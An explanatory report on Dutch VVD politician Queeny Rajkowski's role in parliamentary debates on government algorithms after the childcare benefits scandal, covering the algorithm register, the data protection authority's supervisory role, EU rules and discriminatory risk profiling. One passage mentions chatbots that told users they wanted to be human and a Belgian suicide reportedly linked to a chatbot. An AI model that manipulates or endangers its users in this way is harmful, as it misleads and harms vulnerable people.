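# Queeny Rajkowski on government algorithm oversight after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

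## What was parliament trying to repair, and what was Rajkowski's part in it?

Queeny Rajkowski is a Dutch politician of the People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), the liberal-conservative party that led every Dutch government between 2010 and mid-2024. She entered the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the lower house of parliament, on 31 March 2021 and was the VVD's spokesperson on digital affairs for most of the next three years. At the time, the House was trying to gain control over the algorithms that government bodies use to make or prepare decisions about citizens. The main reason was the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of people as fraudsters, partly through automated risk selection.

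### The scandal and the remedies

Childcare benefit is a state contribution to the cost of daycare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the income and hours of care that parents report, and claims money back if the figures turn out to be wrong. For years it claimed back a whole year's benefit over small failings, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own share, so a family could suddenly owe tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom officials labelled deliberate offenders could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

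Early in this process, a risk classification model scored applications on how likely they were to contain errors or fraud, and officials then examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so two parents with the same income, hours and daycare centre could have different chances of being checked. A check was not yet an accusation, but it was dangerous because the repayment rules were so harsh.

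In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its handling of nationality data. The AP found three breaches: the tax authority had kept Dutch applicants' second nationality on file when it had no bearing on their right to the benefit, had used applicants' nationality in its search for organised fraud, and had used nationality as an indicator in its risk model. The AP judged the processing discriminatory as well as unlawful. The fine covered only the handling of data, not the ruinous repayment demands, which came from the way officials and courts had applied the benefits law.

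A parliamentary committee of inquiry reported on the childcare benefits scandal in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over it the following month. The House then adopted a series of motions, including calls from Jesse Klaver, leader of the green-left party GroenLinks, for a public list of government algorithms and an end to the use of nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in risk models. In a budget meeting on 14 November 2022, his party colleague Kauthar Bouchallikh argued that a fairly small investment in such measures now could prevent a gigantic repair operation later, like the one the benefits scandal had required, according to the verbatim record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2022).

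Three remedies dominated the debates that followed:

- An algorithm register is a public website on which government bodies describe the algorithms they use.
- An algorithm supervisor, a task that went to the AP in January 2023, watches over the use of algorithms and coordinates the work of other regulators.
- Limits on risk profiling restrict which characteristics the government may use when it selects people for checks.

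Members disagreed about how much of the damage to blame on the algorithm, which matters for what each remedy could achieve. At the same budget meeting, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP), who had helped to expose the scandal, argued that the algorithms had caused it and that selection by origin or neighbourhood violated basic human rights. Danai van Weerdenburg of the radical-right Party for Freedom (PVV) disagreed, saying her party objected to what tax officials had done with the results but did not want nationality taken out of algorithms. Barbara Kathmann of the Labour Party (PvdA) also pointed to the officials, but she argued that even after an algorithm has been registered, tested and certified, someone behind a desk can still call a citizen a fraudster because the system labelled them one.

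The AP treated the use of nationality in the model as a breach in itself, regardless of what officials did next, which counts against Van Weerdenburg's version. Kathmann's point still holds, because making an algorithm visible in a register or banning an indicator doesn't change how an official interprets a score.

### Rajkowski's portfolios, and how to read the record

Rajkowski was not yet a member when the House adopted those first motions in early 2021. She joined after the March 2021 elections, when the House also set up a separate committee for Digital Affairs. She became the VVD's spokesperson on digitisation, government IT, telecommunications, cybersecurity and the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD). Government algorithms were one of many subjects she covered.

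Rajkowski was on leave from 8 December 2023 until 29 March 2024. When she returned, she resumed the digitisation, cybersecurity and AIVD portfolios and took on childcare as well. When the cabinet of Dick Schoof took office in July 2024, her portfolio changed to asylum, migration, the AIVD and racism, which ended her time as digital spokesperson. She went on leave again on 31 March 2026, and Ruud Verkuijlen replaced her. Such replacements normally last sixteen weeks, so his would end in July 2026.

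In the parliamentary record, a member's speeches and the motions she signed are usually better evidence of her own position than her votes. Rajkowski chose the subject and words of her speeches, although a spokesperson who says "the VVD wants" is also stating a party line. Members also put their own names to the motions they table or support. But the House normally votes by show of hands, and the clerks record the result per party. After the 2021 election, a VVD vote in favour counted for all 34 of the party's seats, including Rajkowski's, whatever she thought. Individual names appear only in a roll-call vote, which a member has to request.

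A motion is a short text in which the House asks the government to do something. It carries political weight but is not legally binding. Members usually table motions in a two-minute debate, a brief plenary follow-up to a committee debate with ministers. They can also hold a motion over, which postpones the vote, or withdraw it. An adopted motion may still lead to little. In November 2022 Bouchallikh complained that the motion on the register was almost two years old and that the government seemed hardly to have begun. Rajkowski had met the same problem on other issues. When Leijten told her that ministers were ignoring joint VVD and SP motions on foreign espionage, she said she recognised the complaint, because motions were not always carried out, or not in the way or at the speed a member wanted. Her signature on a motion is therefore good evidence that she wanted something done, but much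 weaker evidence that she brought it about.

### Who spoke for the VVD

On 22 March 2022 the Digital Affairs committee debated digital government, data use, algorithms and digital identity with Alexandra van Huffelen, the new state secretary for digitalisation. Each member had four minutes, and according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), Rajkowski used hers to raise five points. She asked whether the government could keep suppliers from countries with hostile cyber programmes out of critical government systems, and how the planned European digital identity would relate to the Dutch one. She wanted government websites and apps to work for older people and people with a mental disability. She thought the AP should share the supervision of artificial intelligence with regulators for particular sectors. She also said that fear of privacy law kept grid operators from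 sharing data with municipalities.

Rajkowski did not mention the benefits scandal in her speech. Bouchallikh, who spoke after her, used it to argue for a compulsory human rights test and a national register. Discrimination came up when Stephan van Baarle of DENK, a party that campaigns against racism, asked Rajkowski whether the law should require safeguards against it in the design of algorithms. She was interested but did not commit herself.

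Algorithms were on the agenda of the budget meeting of 14 November 2022. The government had sent the House a letter on public control of algorithms, answers to questions about an audit of nine government algorithms, and a response to a study of human rights and profiling by the Rathenau Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. Rajkowski spoke first, and her opening speech was about other things, so a quick reading of the meeting may suggest that she ignored algorithms altogether.

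She began with deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, and wanted the technology restricted and partly banned. On cybersecurity, she proposed a quality mark for the IT suppliers of small businesses and regular cyber exercises for companies outside the vital sectors. She wanted stricter rules on Chinese technology in sectors such as energy and payments, and an emergency plan in case the undersea cables were sabotaged. She finished with the shared digital infrastructure that government bodies use to exchange data. She mentioned AI itself in one sentence near the start, saying that the House would hold a further debate on its opportunities, partly at the VVD's request.

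Van Weerdenburg, the next speaker, attributed this kind of selection to short speaking time and to each member having developed a favourite subject. She said the VVD colleague was always sharp on cybersecurity, D66 (a social-liberal party) watched over privacy, and the SP and GroenLinks kept pressing for fair algorithms. Leijten took this as a sneer at her subject. Van Weerdenburg replied that she hadn't meant it that way, and that members have to choose when they only have four minutes to speak.

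The remark fits the rest of the morning. Bouchallikh and Leijten pressed the government on human rights tests, and Bouchallikh also asked when it would ban the use of ethnicity and nationality in risk models for law enforcement. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 wanted the tax authority's algorithms in the register, and a supervisor that would start with the government and could impose fines. With so many others raising the subject, Rajkowski's silence about it in a prepared speech is weak evidence that she opposed it, though it does show that she chose to spend her own time on other topics.

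Shortly before lunch, Marieke Koekkoek of the pro-European party Volt asked whether the AP had the staff and expertise for all the tasks coming its way. Rajkowski interrupted to ask whether Volt agreed that supervision of AI should become more fluid, so that the AP could act together with the regulator of the sector concerned. She said the AP might know a lot about personal data, but perhaps not everything about the use of algorithms at, for example, the flower auction. Koekkoek said she could imagine something like that, and compared it to a judge who consults an expert on how a particular industry works.

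According to the Tweede Kamer's record, Rajkowski returned eight months later to the point she had made in March about the knowledge and organisation of regulators. Her example came from commerce, and she did not connect it to the scandal, which had arisen inside a government office.

Rajkowski spoke for the VVD again in the committee's debate on artificial intelligence on 25 January 2023. On 15 February, the same committee held a debate devoted entirely to algorithms and data ethics in central government. Of all these meetings, this one was the most closely related to the scandal. The agenda in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) included the government's plan for the new supervisor, a progress letter on the register, and the government's replies to *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International's report on the scandal as a case of discrimination by algorithm. Rajkowski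 still held the digital portfolio, but her name is not on the attendance list. Hawre Rahimi attended for the VVD, and Roelien Kamminga, also of the VVD, chaired the meeting.

Martijn Buijsse spoke for the party in the algorithm debate of 28 January 2025, half a year after Rajkowski had moved to the asylum and migration portfolio.

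## What did she do about the algorithm register?

The algorithm register was mainly the work of other parties. Rajkowski did not mention it in the debate of 22 March 2022, where several colleagues pressed for a national version. A month later she withdrew a VVD policy paper proposing another way to make algorithms more open. In 2023, while she was digital spokesperson, the VVD voted as a party for compulsory registration of new high-risk algorithms in central government.

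### How the register works

Each government body writes and maintains its own entries, and a central website collects them. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), State Secretary Van Huffelen wrote that an entry should cover the algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and whether its use is proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. She later said an entry should also show what the algorithm looks like and whether the organisation has carried out a human rights test and a data protection assessment.

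The amount of detail in a register entry matters a great deal. If the tax authority had registered only the purpose of its childcare benefits model, such as selecting applications for checks, nobody could have seen from the entry that nationality was one of the indicators. A list of the data used would have shown it. In March 2022, Dekker-Abdulaziz asked for the register to state which data an algorithm uses, under what conditions, and what the result means for people.

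Van Huffelen wanted the register to contain at least the high-risk algorithms, but the government had not yet decided which ones those were. It planned to follow the AI Act, an EU law then under negotiation. In the March debate she suggested that an algorithm that uses personal data might belong in a different class from one about rubbish on the street. Leijten disagreed, saying that an algorithm about rubbish reveals a lot about which neighbourhoods the government targets, and that those are usually the poorest.

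Algorithms for law enforcement were exempt, although organisations could still publish part of the information. Van Huffelen argued that people could misuse the details and that publishing them could hinder investigations.

The register filled slowly at first. On 28 March 2023, three months after the launch, Rahimi counted 109 entries. Van Baarle put the number at 28, compared with 86 algorithms that ministries had reported to the Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance. He said he had relied on the Court's inventory, so he and Rahimi were probably counting different things. Even 109 was low for a country with about 350 municipalities, plus ministries and agencies.

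### From the first motion to the launch

In early 2021, Klaver submitted a motion asking the government to set up an algorithm register. Laurens Dassen, the leader of Volt, followed with a motion to make it compulsory for government bodies. Amsterdam and Rotterdam already had their own registers, but had filled them in differently. By March 2022, the national government still had no timetable. Van Huffelen wanted to run pilots first to work out how to classify algorithms by risk. Kathmann, who was also speaking for Volt that day, didn't see what was left to find out, since the House had already received so much material on what a register should contain.

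In October 2022 Van Huffelen promised to make registration compulsory. She also asked organisations whose algorithms had recently been reviewed to publish as many of them as possible before the end of the year. On 21 December she announced the first version of the register in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, citing the motions by Klaver and Dassen. Registration was still voluntary, and the government did not expect to make it compulsory before 2024. It first wanted to define which algorithms the requirement would cover and test whether organisations could comply.

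### What Rajkowski said in March 2022

The debate of 22 March 2022 took place in the middle of this process. Bouchallikh wanted the national register to show who used which algorithms. She argued that a citizen's risk of being harmed by an algorithm should not depend on the municipality they live in. Dekker-Abdulaziz asked what the government had learned from the cities, and Kathmann warned that a register citizens couldn't understand would be no use to them.

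According to the Tweede Kamer's verbatim record, none of the five points in Rajkowski's opening speech concerned the register, and she did not bring it up later in the meeting. Her interruptions were about the cost of a government-built cloud, the reliability of the app for logging in to government services, data sharing by grid operators and the purchase of Chinese equipment. She came closest when she told Van Baarle that municipalities are responsible for their own algorithms but are short of experts. That could be an argument for national help or against a new duty to register, but she drew neither conclusion.

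In her closing remarks she said that AI and algorithms deserved a debate of their own. The committee could then also discuss the report on AI by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government on long-term questions. She said that the subject carried risks and that there was too little time that evening to deal with it properly.

Here too, her silence is weak evidence that she opposed the register. The House had already adopted the motions for one, so a member who agreed with them had little need to argue for it again.

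### The note she inherited and withdrew

The VVD had put forward ideas about openness before the childcare benefits scandal brought down the cabinet. In May 2019 Jan Middendorp, Rajkowski's predecessor, submitted an initiative note, a policy paper in which a member asks the House to endorse proposals. In *Menselijke grip op algoritmen* ("human control of algorithms"), Middendorp (2019) started from the view that most algorithms improve people's lives and that the government should not go too far with new rules and bans. His examples included online bookshops, children's use of social media, hospital treatment and a woman who misses out on a government job because an algorithm selects only men.

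Middendorp did not propose a public register, and he was sceptical about full transparency. He gave four reasons:

- Publishing everything could endanger security and privacy.
- Companies would have to reveal commercially sensitive information.
- People could use the published rules of a government service to get around them.
- The source code of a self-learning system explains little about its decisions.

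He preferred what he called "meaningful" transparency. He wanted people to know that an algorithm had played a part in a decision and what the decision was based on, and to get a simplified explanation or an illustration of how the algorithm worked. His third reason is close to the one Van Huffelen later gave for the law enforcement exception.

Middendorp borrowed ideas for supervision from financial risk management and annual reports. Organisations would report on their high-risk algorithms, the possible harm to people, their internal controls and the results the algorithms produced. Outside parties such as accountants would check the organisations' work, and a new public supervisor would enforce the system. Most of this would happen after an algorithm was in use. He thought it impossible to assess every algorithm in advance, because there were too many and self-learning ones could change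 their own rules. A government taskforce would work out the details.

Both his plan and the register would have forced organisations to disclose something about their riskiest algorithms. His plan also covered companies, not just the government, and included a supervisor from the start. But citizens would have had to look for the information in each organisation's reports, while the register puts its entries in one public place.

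The government replied in April 2020. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de Staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2020), three members of the cabinet said they largely agreed with Middendorp but rejected his main proposals on supervision. They saw no need for a separate supervisor, which would overlap and compete with existing regulators, especially the AP. They also thought it was too early to make companies report on their algorithms, because there were no specific standards to report against.

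The same letter dealt with a duty to notify the authorities of algorithms with far-reaching effects, an early proposal similar to compulsory registration. The House had asked for this duty in earlier motions. The government chose instead to develop an impact assessment, which it might later combine with a duty to publish.

In a second letter to the Tweede Kamer on 15 October 2020, the same three also rejected the taskforce. They thought the government already had enough consultation bodies and advisers, and gave the work to a project group of civil servants with a public research agenda. They also announced that work would start that year on a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, which became the IAMA and is meant to help organisations find and deal with human rights risks early.

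After Middendorp left the House, Rajkowski took over his note and withdrew it. She informed the Speaker in a one-sentence letter, *Brief van het lid Rajkowski houdende overname en intrekking van de initiatiefnota* (2022), which the House received on 22 April.

She gave no reason, so the withdrawal doesn't show whether she disagreed with the proposals. A month earlier she had praised another of Middendorp's initiatives, on the Dutch digital identity, and had asked the government about the supervision of AI. Because of the letter, the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, misleadingly lists the paper as the "Initiatiefnota-Rajkowski", although Middendorp wrote it and Rajkowski's only recorded act as its owner was to withdraw it.

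### Should registration be compulsory?

Once the register existed, the argument moved on to whether government bodies could stay out of it. The Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* records the two-minute debate of 28 March 2023, which covered most of the practical arguments on both sides.

The main argument for compulsory registration is that under a voluntary system, a ministry can publish its carefully tested algorithms and delay publishing the doubtful ones. Van Baarle and Kathmann (2023), in *Motie van de leden Van Baarle en Kathmann*, therefore asked the government to require registration of all high-risk algorithms before the end of the year, whatever happened to the AI Act.

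Van Huffelen advised against the motion. She still had to decide exactly what belonged in the register, and she preferred to rely on voluntary cooperation for the time being. She also wanted a single European definition of high risk, because many of the algorithms that Dutch organisations use come from abroad. In her letter of October 2022, she had also pointed out that the AI Act would have its own public database of high-risk systems, so organisations might end up registering the same algorithm twice under different rules.

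Van Baarle lost patience with this. He said that when he asked for safeguards in supplier contracts, the state secretary pointed to a government framework that was still being written, and when he asked for concrete rules in that framework, she pointed to the AI Act. He also doubted whether the European definition, which he understood to rely on a list of sectors, would cover every algorithm that could discriminate.

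The argument for waiting seems stronger for a small municipality than for a ministry. A municipality with few experts might have to do the work twice if the definition changed. A ministry about to introduce a new high-risk algorithm should already have most of the information, and correcting an entry later is not much work.

Some members thought that even a complete register would not be enough. Kathmann pointed out that an entry does not give full insight into the algorithm, and she asked the government to study the use of expert teams with confidential access. Evert Jan Slootweg of the Christian Democrats (CDA) argued that citizens often don't know that an algorithm played a part in a decision and so have no reason to look it up. He wanted government bodies to tell people, within two years, which personal data and algorithms they had used in a decision. Van Huffelen left both motions to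 the judgement of the House.

Rahimi spoke for the VVD in this debate, although Rajkowski was still digital spokesperson. He said he was pleased to see the number of entries grow every week and suggested that all algorithms should be in a single register. He tabled no motions and did not say whether registration should be compulsory.

### The motions and the VVD's votes

In the same debate, Leijten asked the government in motion no. 987 to drop the law enforcement exception. She argued that the algorithms it covers can have drastic consequences and must not lead to discrimination or exclusion. Van Huffelen advised against the motion for the reasons she had given before. Van Baarle asked how officials would decide which details to withhold, arguing that the choice would be arbitrary without guidance. Van Huffelen promised to write more about this in the government's framework.

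Leijten then softened her text, and the House voted on it as no. 1001, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. The new version still ended the blanket exception, but it let an organisation withhold an algorithm if publishing it would harm an investigation. The organisation would have to give reasons and let the supervisor inspect how the algorithm worked. This met much of Van Huffelen's objection, because a suspect would learn nothing and the supervisor could still check for discrimination.

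Dekker-Abdulaziz proposed a narrower form of compulsory registration on 13 June 2023, in a meeting on the annual reports of three ministries. The Tweede Kamer (2023) lists both Rajkowski and Rahimi as present. Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) noted that organisations were making little use of the register and the IAMA. She asked the government to require both for every new high-risk algorithm in central government, and to have each ministry report to the House every year on its progress with the register.

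An earlier motion by Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz had gone further on the IAMA. It covered any algorithm the government uses to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and asked for the assessments to be published where possible. In October 2022, Van Huffelen had called a compulsory assessment desirable but was still studying how to fit it in with existing privacy assessments and the AI Act. The 2023 motion left existing algorithms out of the new duty, so an old risk model could stay in use without an IAMA.

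The House adopted the motion by a large majority, the IT magazine Computable reported. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Jaarverslagen en slotwetten BZK, EZK en JenV 2022 inzake digitalisering* (2023) lists the VVD among the parties the chair read out first, which by custom are those in favour. Rajkowski was the VVD's digital spokesperson at the time, but the vote doesn't show how much she influenced the party's choice.

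The VVD also supported a motion on the register (no. 1286) by Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist party New Social Contract (NSC), after a debate on 20 February 2025. Only the CDA voted against it, according to the Tweede Kamer (2025). Rajkowski was no longer digital spokesperson by then, so this vote is even weaker evidence of her own view.

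## Who did she think should supervise algorithms?

Rajkowski accepted that the AP would become the watchdog for algorithms, but in three debates between March 2022 and January 2023 she argued that regulators with knowledge of a particular sector should also take part. The government largely agreed, and left every other regulator in charge of its own field. Other members worried more about whether the AP had enough money and power, which she said little about.

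### What the AP can and cannot do

The VVD had agreed to an algorithm supervisor before the first of those debates. In the coalition agreement of 15 December 2021, the party and its partners promised checks on algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and a supervisor to oversee them. They also set aside money for the AP.

Van Huffelen set out the details a year later in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Inrichtingsnota algoritmetoezichthouder* (2022), a design note she sent to the House on 22 December. The AP would get 1 million euros for the task in 2023, 2 million in 2024, 3 million in 2025 and 3.6 million a year from 2026. The AP began this work in January 2023 and set up a new department, the Directorate for the Coordination of Algorithms.

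The directorate gathers signs of risks that cut across sectors and shares its analysis. It helps other regulators work together and encourages them to explain the rules in the same way, so that an organisation under two regulators doesn't get different answers.

The ministry had consulted nine regulators and held four sessions with experts before settling on this. Many of the experts said there could not be a single regulator for algorithms and AI, because judging a system's risk takes knowledge of the field where people use it. They saw little use in a new complaints desk, since citizens already faced a confusing number of them.

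Coordinating is a much weaker power than enforcing. If the directorate notices that several banks' credit models disadvantage the same group of customers, it can warn the financial regulators and suggest a joint explanation of the rules, but it cannot order the banks to change anything. The AP can act against the banks itself only if the models process personal data in breach of data protection law. It can then impose orders and fines, as it did with the tax authority in 2021, before it took on the coordination task. For this older work on algorithms, the AP received a separate 2.61 million euros a year from 2023, more than twice what it got for coordination in the first year.

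Van Huffelen left open whether the algorithm supervisor would later get more powers, such as checking whether government bodies filled in the register or investigating whether they had skipped their human rights assessments. Some of these powers would need new legislation.

### Her case for sectoral knowledge

On 22 March 2022, Rajkowski called for shared supervision because AI affects every sector, according to the Tweede Kamer. Regulators already cooperated informally, and she asked how that was going and whether it could become more formal. She probably meant an AI working group in which regulators had been sharing knowledge and cases since 2020.

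Van Huffelen replied that the AP was open to cooperation and would hold sessions with other regulators and experts in April and May. She thought the task could be shared beyond the AP, and that part of it, such as supervising the algorithms on large social media platforms, might even go to the European level. Van Huffelen did not say whether the cooperation would become more formal, and Rajkowski did not press her. The list of promises the chair read out at the end included one to Rajkowski about government purchasing, but none about supervision.

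Rajkowski returned to her example of the flower auction on 25 January 2023, in the AI debate she had requested. Bouchallikh was asking whether the AP had enough staff and powers when Rajkowski interrupted. She said the VVD shared the concern about the supervisor, but then turned to expertise. According to the Tweede Kamer, she had visited the auction, where people were working on AI for self-driving flower carts. She thought such a system had less impact on human rights, so the AP would need to draw on knowledge of the sector in its assessments, as well as its knowledge of human rights and privacy law.

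This differed slightly from her argument in March 2022, when she wanted several regulators to share the responsibility. Now she spoke as if the AP would assess the flower carts itself and needed to learn how an auction works. Under the design note, the AP had no such role. If the carts don't process personal data, the AP has no enforcement power over them, even if it understands auctions.

Health care is a better example for her case. Van Huffelen later explained that when an algorithm processes patients' personal data, both the AP and the health care inspectorate may have the power to act, and they then have to agree how to enforce the rules. A data protection specialist can judge whether a hospital may use the data, but may know too little about medicine to judge whether the resulting advice is safe.

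Rajkowski had put her question about the flower carts to Bouchallikh, and neither minister responded to it. But their answers to other members fitted her view. Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs and climate policy, said the new directorate would coordinate what happened in the various sectors but still had to work out how. Van Huffelen said the AP had two roles, applying privacy law to algorithms itself and coordinating other regulators as they became active in their own fields.

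### The letter she was expecting

In the same interruption, Rajkowski said that the VVD had already asked the government for a letter on sectoral supervision and what she called value-driven supervision. She thought the letter was on its way and asked what GroenLinks wanted to add. She did not mention the design note, which the House had received a month earlier and which dealt with many of the same issues.

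The closest match after the debate is a letter from Van Huffelen of 24 May 2023, published by the Tweede Kamer. It deals with the subject of Rajkowski's request, but Van Huffelen named neither her nor the request, and each of its three parts has another origin:

- The report on a meeting with regulators matches a promise to Van Weerdenburg, who had asked in January for a short account of such talks.
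- The explanation of whether the AP could overrule other regulators goes back to the algorithm debate of 15 February, which Rajkowski did not attend.
- The last part answers seven questions that Rahimi had asked on 28 March.

The meeting had taken place on 27 March with seven regulators, including the AP, the central bank, the human rights institute and the regulators for consumer markets, financial markets and the media. They agreed that they needed to coordinate their work on AI without leaving gaps or getting in each other's way. The financial regulators and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure pointed out that they already had a lot of experience supervising algorithms. Some participants warned against setting up too many consultation bodies.

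Four of the regulators, including the AP, already had a joint platform for digital supervision. In March 2023 it announced two "chambers", one for online platforms and one for explaining the rules on algorithms and AI, and said regulators from outside the platform would take part. This arrangement was more formal than the working group that existed when Rajkowski raised the matter a year earlier. But the regulators announced it themselves, and Van Huffelen did not link it to the VVD.

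Van Huffelen said that the AP could not overrule other regulators. Each regulator decides how to use its own powers, even when an algorithm is involved. This protected the role of sectoral regulators, as Rajkowski wanted, but it also meant that nobody could settle a disagreement between two regulators.

Rahimi had asked whether the AP knew enough to test everything, which is close to Rajkowski's point about the auction. Van Huffelen replied that the AP supervised compliance with data protection law, not everything to do with AI, and had enough expertise for that. Rahimi also suggested that an auditor check algorithms every year, as an accountant checks a municipality's figures. The VVD note that Rajkowski had withdrawn contained a similar idea. Van Huffelen pointed to the existing work of the Court of Audit and the government's internal auditors, and said she was looking into regular audits.

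### Was expertise the main problem?

Bouchallikh welcomed Rajkowski's point about sectoral knowledge but was more worried about money. She said research had shown that the AP needed about twice its budget for its existing tasks. If it also had to build up knowledge of all kinds of sectors, the House might find out a year later that it should have given the AP more money.

Kathmann had made a similar complaint in March 2022. The AP had said it needed 100 million euros to investigate, enforce the rules and impose serious fines, and the government was offering 8 million extra. These figures were for the AP as a whole, not just for algorithms. She asked twice how the AP was supposed to manage, and Van Huffelen didn't answer either time.

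Van Huffelen replied in January 2023, after reading out an answer from ChatGPT that she said was meaningless. She said she had discussed the budget with the AP, which had enough to set up the new task, and promised to review the budget every year from around the start of 2024. She also told the committee that the budget would rise from 1 million to 3.6 million euros the following year, although her design note put it at 2 million for 2024 and 3.6 million only in 2026.

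Sharing the work would have left the AP with less to do, but the other regulators would have needed experts too. Rajkowski did not ask for more money for any of them in the debates of March 2022 and January 2023.

Leijten thought the AP lacked authority as well as money. In *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2023), motion no. 988, she called it an "expertise centre" rather than an algorithm supervisor. She asked the government to equip it to supervise how algorithms work, how organisations use them and what they contain. Her description fits the AP's new task, which came with no new power to intervene, better than it fits the AP as a whole, which could already fine organisations whose algorithms broke data protection law.

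An earlier motion was closer to what Rajkowski wanted. Van Baarle, Den Haan and Simons (2021), in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*, motion no. 33, asked for algorithms to be checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. They wanted to strengthen the watchdog role of existing regulators, so that someone would step in when an algorithm violated people's rights. Less than two months later, the coalition parties promised checks on the same three points. Van Huffelen cited the motion in her design note, and presented her talks with regulators as the follow-up to a promise the government had made in response to the motion.

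Rajkowski signed neither motion. The published texts list only the members who tabled them, so they don't show how the VVD voted.

Her argument about expertise is weakest for the kind of algorithm that led to these debates. The AP did not need special knowledge of daycare to establish that the tax authority had misused nationality data, although a specialist regulator may know more than the AP about the work of an auction or a hospital. According to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, a 2019 study had found no legal gaps in regulators' powers over government algorithms. In 2022 the government's internal auditors found that organisations often set no clear requirements before developing an algorithm and usually had no arrangements for checking it afterwards, problems that more sectoral expertise at the regulators would not have fixed.

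### European rules instead of Dutch ones

Rajkowski's views on supervision were part of a wider preference for European rules. In the January 2023 debate she said that the VVD wanted to keep a close eye on the ethical side of AI, but that the EU should set the rules. Separate Dutch rules would create bureaucracy and slow down innovation. She asked Adriaansens to work for three things in Europe:

- People should always know when they are talking to a system and not a person, whether they are dealing with the government or a company.
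- The Netherlands should cooperate more with like-minded countries such as Japan, Singapore and Canada.
- Developers should build human values into advanced AI, with ethical guidance before it reaches the market. She made this request on behalf of the Party for the Animals as well.

Adriaansens said that the draft AI Act already covered most of the first request, listed the government's existing work on the second and promised to take the third into the European negotiations. Rajkowski was satisfied with the answers and complimented the government, though she said she was not completely content.

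Dekker-Abdulaziz asked Adriaansens what would happen if the Netherlands wanted to protect human rights better than other member states did. Adriaansens replied that stricter national rules would harm the country's position in the long run, and that it should try to persuade the other countries instead. Two months later, some regulators told Van Huffelen at a meeting that companies might move to another member state to avoid extra Dutch rules and serve Dutch consumers from there, leaving those consumers with less protection.

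That is a serious objection to separate rules for companies, but it doesn't apply to the tax authority, which cannot move to another country and has no foreign competitors. The Netherlands could have set stricter rules for its own government without any of these effects, though Rajkowski did not make this distinction in the debate.

Van Weerdenburg was so unhappy with the government's answers in January that she requested a two-minute debate. Rajkowski told her she saw no need for one, but when it took place on 28 March 2023, Rajkowski used it to table her own motion, no. 997. The Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* shows that chatbots were now her main concern. She mentioned some that had told users they wanted to be human, and a newspaper report about a suicide in Belgium that was said to involve a chatbot.

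In the motion she asked the government to list the harm that AI could do to Dutch society. She also wanted it to ask organisations how they were taking responsibility for reducing the risks before the AI Act applied, and to report back by the summer. Adriaansens left the motion to the judgement of the House. Rajkowski did not mention the AP or any other regulator, so until the European rules applied, her proposal relied on organisations to take responsibility themselves. Rahimi asked the VVD's questions about supervision that day, in the algorithm debate just before.

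### Supervision under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides part of the supervision by sector. Normally, financial regulators supervise the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services, and existing product regulators supervise AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. For policing, migration and the courts, each member state must appoint its data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions.

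Like the arrangement Rajkowski asked for in March 2022, this gives several regulators formal roles. But the European Commission had already proposed the same basic division in April 2021, so the resemblance is not evidence that she influenced it.

The division by sector also leaves out the kind of decision at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal. The AI Act treats systems that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits, or who must repay them, as high-risk, but it lets the Netherlands choose which regulator supervises them.

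## How far would she go against discriminatory risk profiling?

Rajkowski signed a motion to find out whether public bodies were following the government's voluntary guide on preventing discrimination by algorithms. When a colleague asked her in March 2022 whether the law should require such safeguards, she called the idea interesting and left the question open. The VVD voted in 2021 to end the use of discriminatory algorithms, but later opposed several more specific motions.

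### How a neutral profile can discriminate

Risk profiling relies on general characteristics that supposedly predict a violation, without concrete information that the person has done something wrong. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) explains that such a profile can discriminate in two ways under the law. Direct discrimination means treating people in comparable situations differently because of a protected characteristic, such as nationality, religion or sex. Indirect discrimination means using a criterion that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, without a good enough reason.

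Suppose a municipality pays benefits to 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a migration background. Its risk profile doesn't include origin, but it selects everyone who shares an address with another household for a check. That applies to half of the recipients with a migration background (100 people) and a tenth of the others (80 people). Recipients with a migration background are therefore five times as likely to be checked as the others.

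Now suppose that 5 percent of the people checked in each group have broken the rules. The municipality finds five offenders with a migration background and four without. In its records, people with a migration background appear to commit most of the fraud, although they break the rules no more often than others. As Weerts points out, selective checks can create a distorted picture that stigmatises a whole group.

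The municipality may still have a defence. An indirect distinction is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, is proportionate, and can't be replaced by a less intrusive method. If people who don't share an address commit fraud just as often, the criterion doesn't help and the defence fails. If sharing an address does predict fraud, the outcome depends on the other conditions, which statistics can't settle.

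### What the guide asks of a public body

The government's guide, *non-discrimination by design*, dates from January 2021 and went to the House that June. It is meant to help organisations find and prevent discrimination while developing an algorithm. Auditdienst Rijk's *Bekendheid, toepasbaarheid en toegevoegde waarde handreiking 'non-discriminatie by design'* (2023), a report by the central government's internal auditors, describes it as 69 pages of questions and examples for project leaders. The questions follow six steps in developing an algorithm and cover legal, technical and organisational issues.

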